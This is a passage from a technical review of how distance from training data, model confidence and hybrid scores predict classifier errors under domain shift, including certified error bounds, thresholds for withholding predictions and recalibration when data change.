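On the text data, Mahalanobis distance raised alarms about as often for the almost harmless shift in reviews as for the harmful one in comments. Nearest-neighbour distance and MMD were much better at telling the two shifts apart. On the census data, both distances and MMD raised an alarm on every batch, even though the model had become more accurate. Confidence also raised an alarm on every batch, so the problem is not limited to distance.

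CALD, the researchers' own method, briefly retrains the model's last layers to keep the right answers on labelled items from the original source while changing its answers on the new batch. These aims conflict when the batch resembles the original data, so the model gets worse on the labelled items, but the conflict largely disappears when the batch differs from that data. CALD raised false alarms on 98% of batches of bank-marketing data, where accuracy had fallen by 4.4 points, just under the limit for a harmful shift.

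The researchers also ran an experiment in two dimensions, where they could control harm and distance separately. Rotating the boundary between two classes caused errors. When they instead moved the inputs along the boundary, which caused no errors, CALD rarely flagged a move of 0.7 standard deviations but did flag one of 2.1.

### Testing whether divergence predicts lost accuracy

Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Divergences*, tested 12 measures of the difference between data sets, called divergences. In about 130 cases, they trained DistilBERT on one data set, tested it on another, and correlated the drop in performance with each divergence. The tasks were labeling each word's part of speech, finding names in a text, and judging whether a review was positive, which is the only one of the three that classifies whole texts.

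| Measure | Grammatical roles | Names | Review sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance | 0.018 | 0.223 | −0.012 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence of word frequencies | 0.407 | 0.484 | 0.709 |
| Ease of telling the sources apart (proxy A-distance) | 0.477 | 0.426 | 0.538 |
| MMD, best version for names | 0.248 | 0.495 | 0.614 |
| Difference in covariance (CORAL) | 0.349 | 0.484 | 0.267 |

Cosine distance was almost unrelated to the loss of performance on two of the tasks and weakly related to it on the third. The researchers call it "an unreliable indicator of performance drop".

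Jensen-Shannon divergence did much better for sentiment. If P and Q are the word frequencies in two data sets and M is their average, it is

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M),

where each sum runs over all words. Suppose that, counting only the words "plot" and "battery", "plot" makes up 80% of occurrences in film reviews and 20% in electronics reviews. M is then 50% for both words, and the divergence is 0.28 with logarithms to base 2. It would be 0 if the frequencies were the same and 1 if the two data sets had no word in common. Kashyap and colleagues used the 10,000 most frequent words and left out very common ones such as "the".

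The cosine distances came from DistilBERT's vectors and the Jensen-Shannon divergences from word counts, so the two measures differ in more than their formulas. The vectors can't be the whole reason for cosine's poor results, because the four versions of MMD used them too and had correlations of 0.52 to 0.62 for sentiment. Kashyap and colleagues also note that cosine had worked well with word frequencies in earlier research on choosing training texts for grammatical analysis.

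The sentiment correlations come from five kinds of review, which give only 20 pairs of different training and test data. If the pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.4 to 0.9 for a correlation of 0.71, and from about −0.45 to 0.45 for a correlation near zero. The true uncertainty is larger because the same data sets appear in several pairs. The evidence still favours word frequencies over cosine distance, but the exact numbers may not apply to other reviews.

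Silhouette scores suggest why cosine did so badly. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when texts lie closer to their own data set than to the nearest other one. With cosine distance, Kashyap and colleagues found scores between −0.18 and −0.25 on the three tasks, so texts tended to lie closer to another data set than to their own. A single average describes such mixed data sets poorly, and the researchers recommend grouping texts by their representations instead of treating each data set as one domain.

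### Losing accuracy and moving to harder texts

A classifier may do worse on new data because the data are unfamiliar, or because they are harder for any classifier. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, separate these causes with two quantities. The source drop is the classifier's score on its own source minus its score on the new data. The target drop is the score that a classifier trained on the new source would get there, minus the score of the original classifier. Therefore

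source drop = target drop + (score within the training source − score within the new source).

The part in brackets is the difference in difficulty between the data sets. It does not depend on how well a classifier transfers from one to the other.

The sentiment classifiers of Arora and colleagues, trained on SST-2 and Yelp, show how much this matters.

| | Trained on SST-2, tested on Yelp | Trained on Yelp, tested on SST-2 |
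|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the training source | 93.8% | 98.2% |
| Accuracy on the new source | 94.4% | 88.9% |
| Accuracy of a classifier trained on the new source | 98.2% | 93.8% |
| Source drop, in points | −0.6 | 9.3 |
| Target drop, in points | 3.8 | 4.9 |

Measured by source drop, one classifier gained slightly and the other lost heavily. Their target drops are nearly equal, because most of the difference in source drop comes from SST-2 being harder than Yelp.

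Many distances between data sets, including Jensen-Shannon divergence and the cosine distance between two centroids, are the same whichever data set is used for training. Swapping the data sets reverses the sign of the difference in difficulty, so these distances can't predict it. At best they predict the average of the two drops, here 4.35 points. The average distance of new texts from the training centroid does change when the data sets are swapped, but for vectors of length 1 the change reflects only how tightly each data set clusters, which may be unrelated to which one is harder to label.

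Calderon and colleagues measured both drops for fine-tuned models on seven tasks. They chose Jensen-Shannon divergence of word frequencies over cosine distance because the divergence had the highest average correlation in the study by Kashyap and colleagues. The table gives rank correlations for four of the tasks, averaged over models.

| Task | Average drop, F1 points | Divergence and source drop | Divergence and target drop | Difference in difficulty and source drop |
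|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews | 3.5 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 2.7 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| Sentiment about particular features | 23.0 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Answering questions | 0.6 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.86 |

The correlation between divergence and source drop ranged from about 0 to 0.5. On the three remaining tasks, where models write questions, summaries or titles, it was between 0.02 and 0.09. Divergence predicted the target drop better than the source drop on every task, as the difference in difficulty would suggest. The correlations in the last column are high partly because the difference in difficulty is one of the two parts of the source drop.

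Divergence was most informative on the two sentiment tasks, where the average drops in performance were largest. It was almost useless for large language models that learned each task from a few examples in the prompt. Their performance fell little when the examples came from another domain, and the correlations between divergence and the source drop ranged from −0.04 to 0.20.

Someone with a new data set usually wants to know the source drop, because it is the loss in performance they will see. Calderon and colleagues argue that predicting performance requires some knowledge of the new source, such as a sample of labelled texts. If people label just 200 of the new texts and the classifier gets 180 right, its accuracy on that source is probably between 86% and 94%. A distance computed without labels does not give such a range by itself.

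### The same shift, different classifiers

AI-text detectors, which classify whether a person or a language model wrote a text, must constantly classify text from new sources because companies keep releasing new models. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, fine-tuned DistilBERT on human-written sentences from scientific abstracts and versions of them rewritten by one language model. They then tested it on sentences rewritten by other models.

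The detectors almost always recognised more than 89% of the sentences from the language model they had trained on, but one trained on output from Meta's Llama 3.3 recognised only 55% of the sentences from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Detectors tended to transfer better between similar models, such as those in Google's Gemini family. The similarity between two sources therefore helps to predict whether a detector trained on one will work on the other.

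Human writing also drifts away from the training data. A detector trained on abstracts from 2010 correctly recognised 85.9% of human sentences from that year, but only 73.4% of those from 2020. Measuring the distance from the 2010 abstracts might reveal the drift, but only labels would show that the detector was misclassifying more human sentences as AI-written.

The size of the loss depends on the detector as well as on the sources. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) reports that every type of detector it tested lost 5 to 30 points of AUROC when trained on one of two collections, ELI5 and HC3, and tested on the other. When trained on ELI5 and tested on HC3, a random forest had an AUROC of 0.634, while RoBERTa had 0.966. A distance computed from word counts or a frozen encoder is the same for both detectors. Only a distance computed from each classifier's own layers could reflect the different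 features they depend on.

*C-HAT-Bench* (2026) found a similar dependence in Chinese. Two detectors both transferred best when trained on news, but the best choice of language model differed between them. Training on text from OpenAI's GPT gave the best transfer for one detector and the worst for the other. Training on text from the language model that produced the test texts did not always give the best result, so a distance of zero between language models does not guarantee the highest accuracy.

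## Using distance to withhold or review predictions

Users of a classifier don't have to act on every prediction. For example, a moderation system can remove comments that it confidently labels toxic and send doubtful ones to a person. This requires a score that ranks predictions by how trustworthy they are, a threshold on that score, and a plan for predictions beyond the threshold. Distance from the training data can be all or part of this score, and it can also help decide what to do with texts whose predictions are withheld.

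### The procedure

1. Freeze the classifier, then compute its confidence and one or two distances on a labelled validation set. Choose the score that ranks errors best, or the simplest one if several are about equal.
2. Decide which limit matters, the error rate among accepted predictions or the number of texts that people can review.
3. Set the threshold on a second labelled set, the calibration set, which played no part in training the classifier or choosing the score.
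4. Decide what happens to the withheld texts.
5. Label a random sample of new texts regularly, and set the threshold again whenever the classifier or the data change.

When scores rank errors about equally well, computing time and the data they require can decide which one to use. In the tests by Khallaf and Sharoff, confidence took about 1.6 seconds to compute per test part, Mahalanobis distance took 5.8 seconds, and scores that run the classifier 20 times took 21.1 seconds. Distance also requires the training texts, or at least their centroids and covariance matrix, which the supplier of a ready-made classifier may not provide.

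If reviewers' time is the only limit, a team can set the threshold without labels. If it can review 10% of its texts, it withholds the 10% with the worst scores. To keep the error rate under a limit, the team needs labels, because neither distance nor confidence reliably estimates how often the classifier is wrong.

### Certified error bounds

Suppose a threshold accepts 208 calibration texts and five of them are errors. The observed error rate is 2.4%, but the true rate on future texts could be higher if the sample was lucky. The Clopper-Pearson bound is the highest true rate that is still plausible. With n accepted texts and E errors, it is the rate u that solves

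Σ C(n, i) uⁱ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summed over i from 0 to E,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i texts out of n. The left side is the probability of seeing E errors or fewer if the true rate is u. With δ = 0.05, a true rate above u would produce so few errors less than 5% of the time. For five errors in 208 texts, u is about 5%. If there are no errors, the equation reduces to u = 1 − δ^(1/n).

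The table shows how many texts a threshold must accept to certify an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence.

| Errors among accepted texts | Accepted texts needed | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 0% |
| 1 | 93 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 124 | 1.6% |
| 5 | 208 | 2.4% |

These numbers apply to a single threshold chosen in advance. Trying 20 thresholds gives 20 chances for one to pass by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of thresholds, so each must pass at 0.0025. A threshold with no errors must then accept 117 texts instead of 59. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, instead test the thresholds in an order fixed beforehand, from strict to loose, and stop at the first failure. This lets each test use the full δ.

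The same paper calculates how many accepted texts a user needs for a good chance of obtaining a certificate. If the target is an error rate of at most 10% and the true rate among accepted texts is 5%, an 80% chance of certification requires 179 accepted texts, or about 224 labelled texts if the threshold accepts four in five. Certifying 50 predicted classes separately requires 450 accepted texts for each class. If the true rate is 9%, the number rises to 13,407 for each class. A score that ranks errors better lowers the true error rate among accepted texts, and so reduces the number of labels needed.

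### What to do with withheld texts

Human review is the most direct option, but it works less well for ambiguous texts because people disagree about them too, as the judges sometimes did in de Andrade and colleagues' study of hard reviews.

Withheld texts can also be labelled and used for retraining, and distance, unlike confidence, can help identify which ones to label. *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks* (Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes uncertainty that comes from too little training data from uncertainty that comes from ambiguous or noisy data. More training data often reduces the first kind, but it does little for a comment that one moderator would call toxic and another would not. A low-confidence text far from the training data is therefore a good candidate for labelling, while a low-confidence text close to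 it may need a clearer labelling rule.

Reading the withheld texts can also show what the training data lack. Khallaf and Sharoff examined the errors that their scores ranked as most uncertain and found long sentences with many clauses, dense punctuation, unusual vocabulary, and subjects such as health and politics that were missing from the training texts.

People should label some accepted texts as well as the withheld ones. Withheld texts are harder than average, so a classifier's accuracy on them is a poor estimate of its accuracy on the texts it accepts. Labeling only withheld texts would also leave errors on accepted texts undetected.

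A third option is to pass the withheld texts to a larger or slower model. That model needs its own calibration on withheld texts, because it will probably be less accurate on them than on ordinary texts.

### A hybrid of distance and confidence

The simplest way to combine distance and confidence is to withhold a prediction if either crosses its threshold. The hybrid score of Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues instead produces a single ranking.

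For each text, compute the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class and the uncertainty, which is one minus the confidence. Two cut-offs then sort the texts into three cases:

1. **Familiar and clear.** If both the distance and the uncertainty are at or below their cut-offs, the score is the rank of the text's uncertainty among familiar texts only.
2. **Familiar but ambiguous.** If the distance is at or below its cut-off but the uncertainty is above its own, the score is the rank of the uncertainty among all texts.
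3. **Unfamiliar.** If the distance is above its cut-off, the score is (1 − α) × the rank of the distance + α × the rank of the uncertainty, both among all texts.

Rank 1 is the most trustworthy. Ranks put the two measures on the same scale, which matters because a Mahalanobis distance can be in the hundreds while uncertainty never exceeds one. The weight α lies between 0 and 1. Confidence still counts for unfamiliar texts because a classifier can often label them correctly.

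The table applies the score to five invented texts for a film-review classifier, with a distance cut-off of 10, an uncertainty cut-off of 0.40 and α = 0.5.

| Text | Prediction | Distance (rank) | Uncertainty (rank) | Hybrid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A superb film." | Correct | 2 (1) | 0.02 (1) | 1 |
| "Superb acting, but the script ruins it." | Wrong | 3 (2) | 0.45 (5) | 5 |
| "Slow at first, but well worth it." | Correct | 4 (3) | 0.20 (4) | 2 |
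| "A superb kettle." | Correct | 30 (4) | 0.04 (2) | 3 |
| "This mascara doesn't run." | Wrong | 40 (5) | 0.15 (3) | 4 |

The first three texts are familiar. The review that starts "Slow at first" has the fourth-lowest uncertainty of all five texts but the second-lowest of the familiar ones, so it scores 2. The review that condemns the script is ambiguous, so its score is its rank among all five texts, which is 5. The kettle text scores 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, and the mascara text scores 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.

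If the classifier withholds two of the five predictions, using the hybrid score withholds both errors. Confidence alone would withhold the script review and the "slow at first" review, and distance alone would withhold the kettle and the mascara, so each would catch one error. Averaging the two ranks for every text, without the cut-offs, would put the mascara first but leave the script review tied with the "slow at first" review at 3.5, because the script review is so close to the training data.

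The numbers in this example were chosen to favour the method. On real data, someone has to choose both cut-offs and α using labelled validation texts. Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues place the cut-offs at percentiles of the training texts' scores. A fine-tuned classifier represents its training texts unusually close to their class centroids, so it is worth checking how many held-out texts fall within the distance cut-off for familiar texts.

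They tested the hybrid with two pretrained models, BERT and ELECTRA, on eight data sets, five of which concern toxic or hateful language. The table gives some of the BERT results as areas under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better. The numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Texts | Confidence | Mahalanobis distance | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic sentences (ParaDetox) | 21.8 | 10.4 | 9.7 |
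| Toxic comments (Jigsaw) | 72.9 | 94.0 | 70.5 |
| Discussion-group messages | 342.6 | 322.7 | 302.4 |
| Film-review sentences, five classes | 495.3 | 460.7 | 464.6 |
| Amazon reviews | 4,050 | 5,097 | 4,051 |

Distance alone beat confidence in eight of the 16 comparisons across both models and all eight data sets. The hybrid beat confidence in 13 and distance in 15. Some of the gains are smaller than the variation between training runs. For example, BERT's scores for confidence on the Jigsaw comments had a standard deviation of 11.2, and the hybrid's gain was 2.4.

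The hybrid rarely does much worse than confidence because it includes confidence as a special case. If the distance cut-off is so low that no text counts as familiar, and α is 1, the hybrid ranks texts exactly as confidence does. With α = 0 it ranks them exactly as distance does. Tuning on a good validation set can therefore move it towards whichever works better. Without a good validation set, a hybrid can do worse than one of its parts, as often happened on the small data sets in the medical study by Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025).

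Vazhentsev and Khamadeev, in *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification improved classification accuracy for ambiguous texts*, also report that the hybrid usually fails to improve on simpler scores when the training and test data differ. This is a problem because distance is included to handle unfamiliar texts. The hybrid probably fails because cut-offs and weights tuned on the old data no longer suit the new data.

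### A test in which distance made things worse

*ShiftGuard*, the image study that found confidence far better than distance at ranking errors, also tested whether adding distance lets a classifier accept more predictions at a certified error rate. It used one network, trained once on CIFAR-10. It used separate sets of images to train the network, choose its best version, compute class centroids, fit the combined scores and set the thresholds, and used the 10,000 test images only at the end.

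*ShiftGuard* measured the Euclidean distance to the centroid of the predicted class, after scaling each feature by its standard deviation. It computed the centroids from correctly classified images only. It also tested entropy, another measure of the classifier's uncertainty, and two combined scores fitted by logistic regression to predict errors. The certified columns show the share of test images accepted at a target error rate of 5%, for three sizes of calibration set.

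| Score | AUROC | Errors among the 5,000 most trusted | Certified, 250 images | Certified, 500 images | Certified, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.923 | 8 | 70.8% | 80.4% | 84.8% |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 8 | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Distance | 0.822 | 48 | None | None | 62.0% |
| Confidence and entropy | 0.924 | 8 | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| All three | 0.881 | 34 | None | 67.7% | 80.6% |

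Errors were farther from the training data on average than correct predictions (0.714 compared with 0.558), so the group form of the hypothesis held. But adding distance to the other two signals lowered the AUROC by 0.042. The 95% interval for this drop, based on 2,000 resamples of the test images, was 0.035 to 0.049. It reflects only the choice of test images, so a network trained from a different starting point could give a different result.

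The certificates are conservative. *ShiftGuard* tried 21 thresholds for each of five scores and three calibration sizes, 315 combinations in all, so each bound had to hold at a δ of 0.05/315, or about 0.00016. With 1,000 calibration images, the chosen entropy threshold accepted 846, of which 15 (1.8%) were errors. The bound on the error rate was 4.0%, about twice the 2.05% measured among accepted test images.

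The strict δ also explains why distance failed with 250 images. By the formula for zero errors, certifying an error rate of 5% requires at least 171 accepted images with no mistakes. On the test set, when each score accepted 70% of the images, the error rate was 0.61% for entropy, 1.59% for all three signals and 2.24% for distance. At those rates, the chance of 171 images with no errors is about 35%, 6% and 2%. Entropy was somewhat lucky to get a certificate with 250 images, but the scores that used distance were unlikely to get one.

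*ShiftGuard* offers three untested explanations for the harm. Distance may mostly repeat what confidence already shows, although the rank correlation between them was only about 0.39. A better distance formula, such as the full Mahalanobis distance, might have worked. Or logistic regression may combine the signals badly, because most correct predictions have almost the same very high confidence and even a small contribution from distance can reorder them. The results fit this last explanation, because the combined score did much worse than entropy when accepting the most trusted half of the images but almost as well when accepting 90% (286 errors compared with 281).

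The hybrid score of Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues would avoid some of that reordering because it doesn't use distance to rank familiar texts against one another, but nobody has tested it on *ShiftGuard*'s images.

### Image studies more favourable to distance

In *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025) found that distance can identify predictions worth keeping. They used six classifiers trained on ImageNet, but computed distances with separate pretrained networks. They treated a prediction as trustworthy if enough training images lay within a set cosine distance of the new image. They tuned the distance limit and the required number of neighbours on part of ImageNet-V2, a newer set of similar photographs, and tested on the rest of it and on ObjectNet, whose photographs differ more from the training data.

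The filter's score measures how much accuracy rises as the filter grows stricter, on a scale where 1 would mean perfect accuracy at every level of coverage. With the most accurate classifier and the best network for computing distances, the filter scored 0.45 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.21 on ObjectNet. The lower score doesn't necessarily mean that distance ranked errors worse on ObjectNet, because the maximum possible score depends on the classifier's accuracy. The classifier was right on 70% of the ImageNet-V2 images but only 27% of the ObjectNet images, so even a perfect ranking would score only about 0.81 and 0.43. The filter achieved roughly half of the possible gain on both sets.

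The choice of representation mattered more. With MobileNet-V2, a small network trained only on ImageNet, the same filter scored 0.19 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.04 on ObjectNet. Kazanskii and Kasianov credit the best network's advantage mainly to its broader training set of 142 million images. They don't compare the filter's effect on accuracy with the effect of filtering by the classifier's own confidence, so their results show that distance helps predict errors, but not that it works better than confidence.

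Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores, including both confidence and distances. They trained two types of network on four image data sets and sorted the foreign data sets into near, middle and far by measured distance. The best group of scores changed with the network and the size of the shift:

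| Images | Convolutional network trained from scratch | Fine-tuned transformer |
|---|---|---|
| From the training source (ranking errors) | Confidence and similar scores | Confidence and similar scores |
| Near | Scores from the raw class scores, before softmax | No consistent winner |
| Middle and far | Cosine to the nearest class centroid and other feature-based scores, alongside one based on the raw class scores | Mostly scores for how badly the main directions of the training data reconstruct an image's features |

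The rows for shifted images measure how well a score separates foreign images from correctly classified native ones, which is a different problem from the one in the first row. It matches error detection when the foreign images belong to new classes.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict which scores would suit a new network, using only measurements of how tightly its training images cluster by class. Their method produced good shortlists of scores for one convolutional network after learning from another. On 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned transformers, its shortlists did no better than random ones of the same size.

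For text, this evidence favours starting with confidence when the new texts come from the same source as the training data, and adding distance only if it improves the ranking on validation data. The results on the large set of outpatient diagnoses, where confidence beat distance, are consistent with this. The toxic sentences in ParaDetox are an exception, because distance ranked errors much better than confidence there.

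The case for distance under a large shift is weaker for text. Most modern text classifiers are fine-tuned transformers, and class centroids had an advantage in the convolutional networks in the comparison but not in the image transformers. In Khallaf and Sharoff's encyclopedia and news tests, distance usually helped less than confidence. It remains untested whether a frozen sentence encoder would filter text predictions as well as the best image network filtered image predictions. Kazanskii and Kasianov leave text to future work. This is partly because the training data of large language models are too big to store as vectors and don't divide naturally into items, though neither problem applies to a classifier trained on a few thousand labelled reviews.

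### Checking again when the data change

A certified bound assumes that the calibration texts and the future texts are independent draws from the same source. If the source changes, the bound still applies to texts from the original source, but the classifier no longer receives those texts.

Priye and colleagues set thresholds for classifiers of requests to a virtual assistant so that at least 90% of accepted predictions would be correct. In the data they used to set the thresholds, about 6% of requests were outside the assistant's scope. When they raised that share to 30%, only 75.3% of accepted predictions were correct.

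If the new share of out-of-scope requests is known, the calibration data can be weighted to match it. If the share rises from 6.25% to 30%, each out-of-scope request gets a weight of 4.8 and each ordinary request a weight of 0.75. Using the exact proportions, Priye and colleagues restored the share of correct predictions to 93.5%, but the classifier accepted only 45.5% of requests. When they had to estimate the proportions, it accepted 68.7% of requests, but only 86.7% of those predictions were correct, which was below the target.

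*Certify or Refuse* (2026) treats the more general case, in which the mix of texts can change in any way but the probability of an error on a given text stays the same. Its method requires unlabelled texts from the new source and a limit on how much more common any kind of text can be there than in the calibration data. A kind of text that appears in the new source but not in the calibration data exceeds any such limit. Distance can serve as a warning, because when new texts are far from every calibration text, probably no weighting can make up for the missing labels.

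Distance can't detect a change in the labelling rule, which Priye and colleagues also simulated by turning some confident, correct predictions into errors without altering the requests. At a severity of 5%, thresholds set with fresh labels kept 91.3% of accepted predictions correct, but the classifier accepted only 51.7% of requests. At 10%, no threshold passed. Routine monitoring, with labels for 5% of requests, detected a 2.5% change within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

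*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends statistical tests for a change in the distribution of representations, followed by reweighting or by fine-tuning on examples from the new source. When the distances rise, the user can label a random sample of the new texts before deciding how to respond. If the error rate among accepted texts is still within the target, the shift may be harmless, as it might be when a film-review classifier is applied to restaurant reviews. If the error rate is above the target, the user needs new calibration labels and perhaps new training data. After any retraining, the user has to recompute the centroids, distances and threshold.
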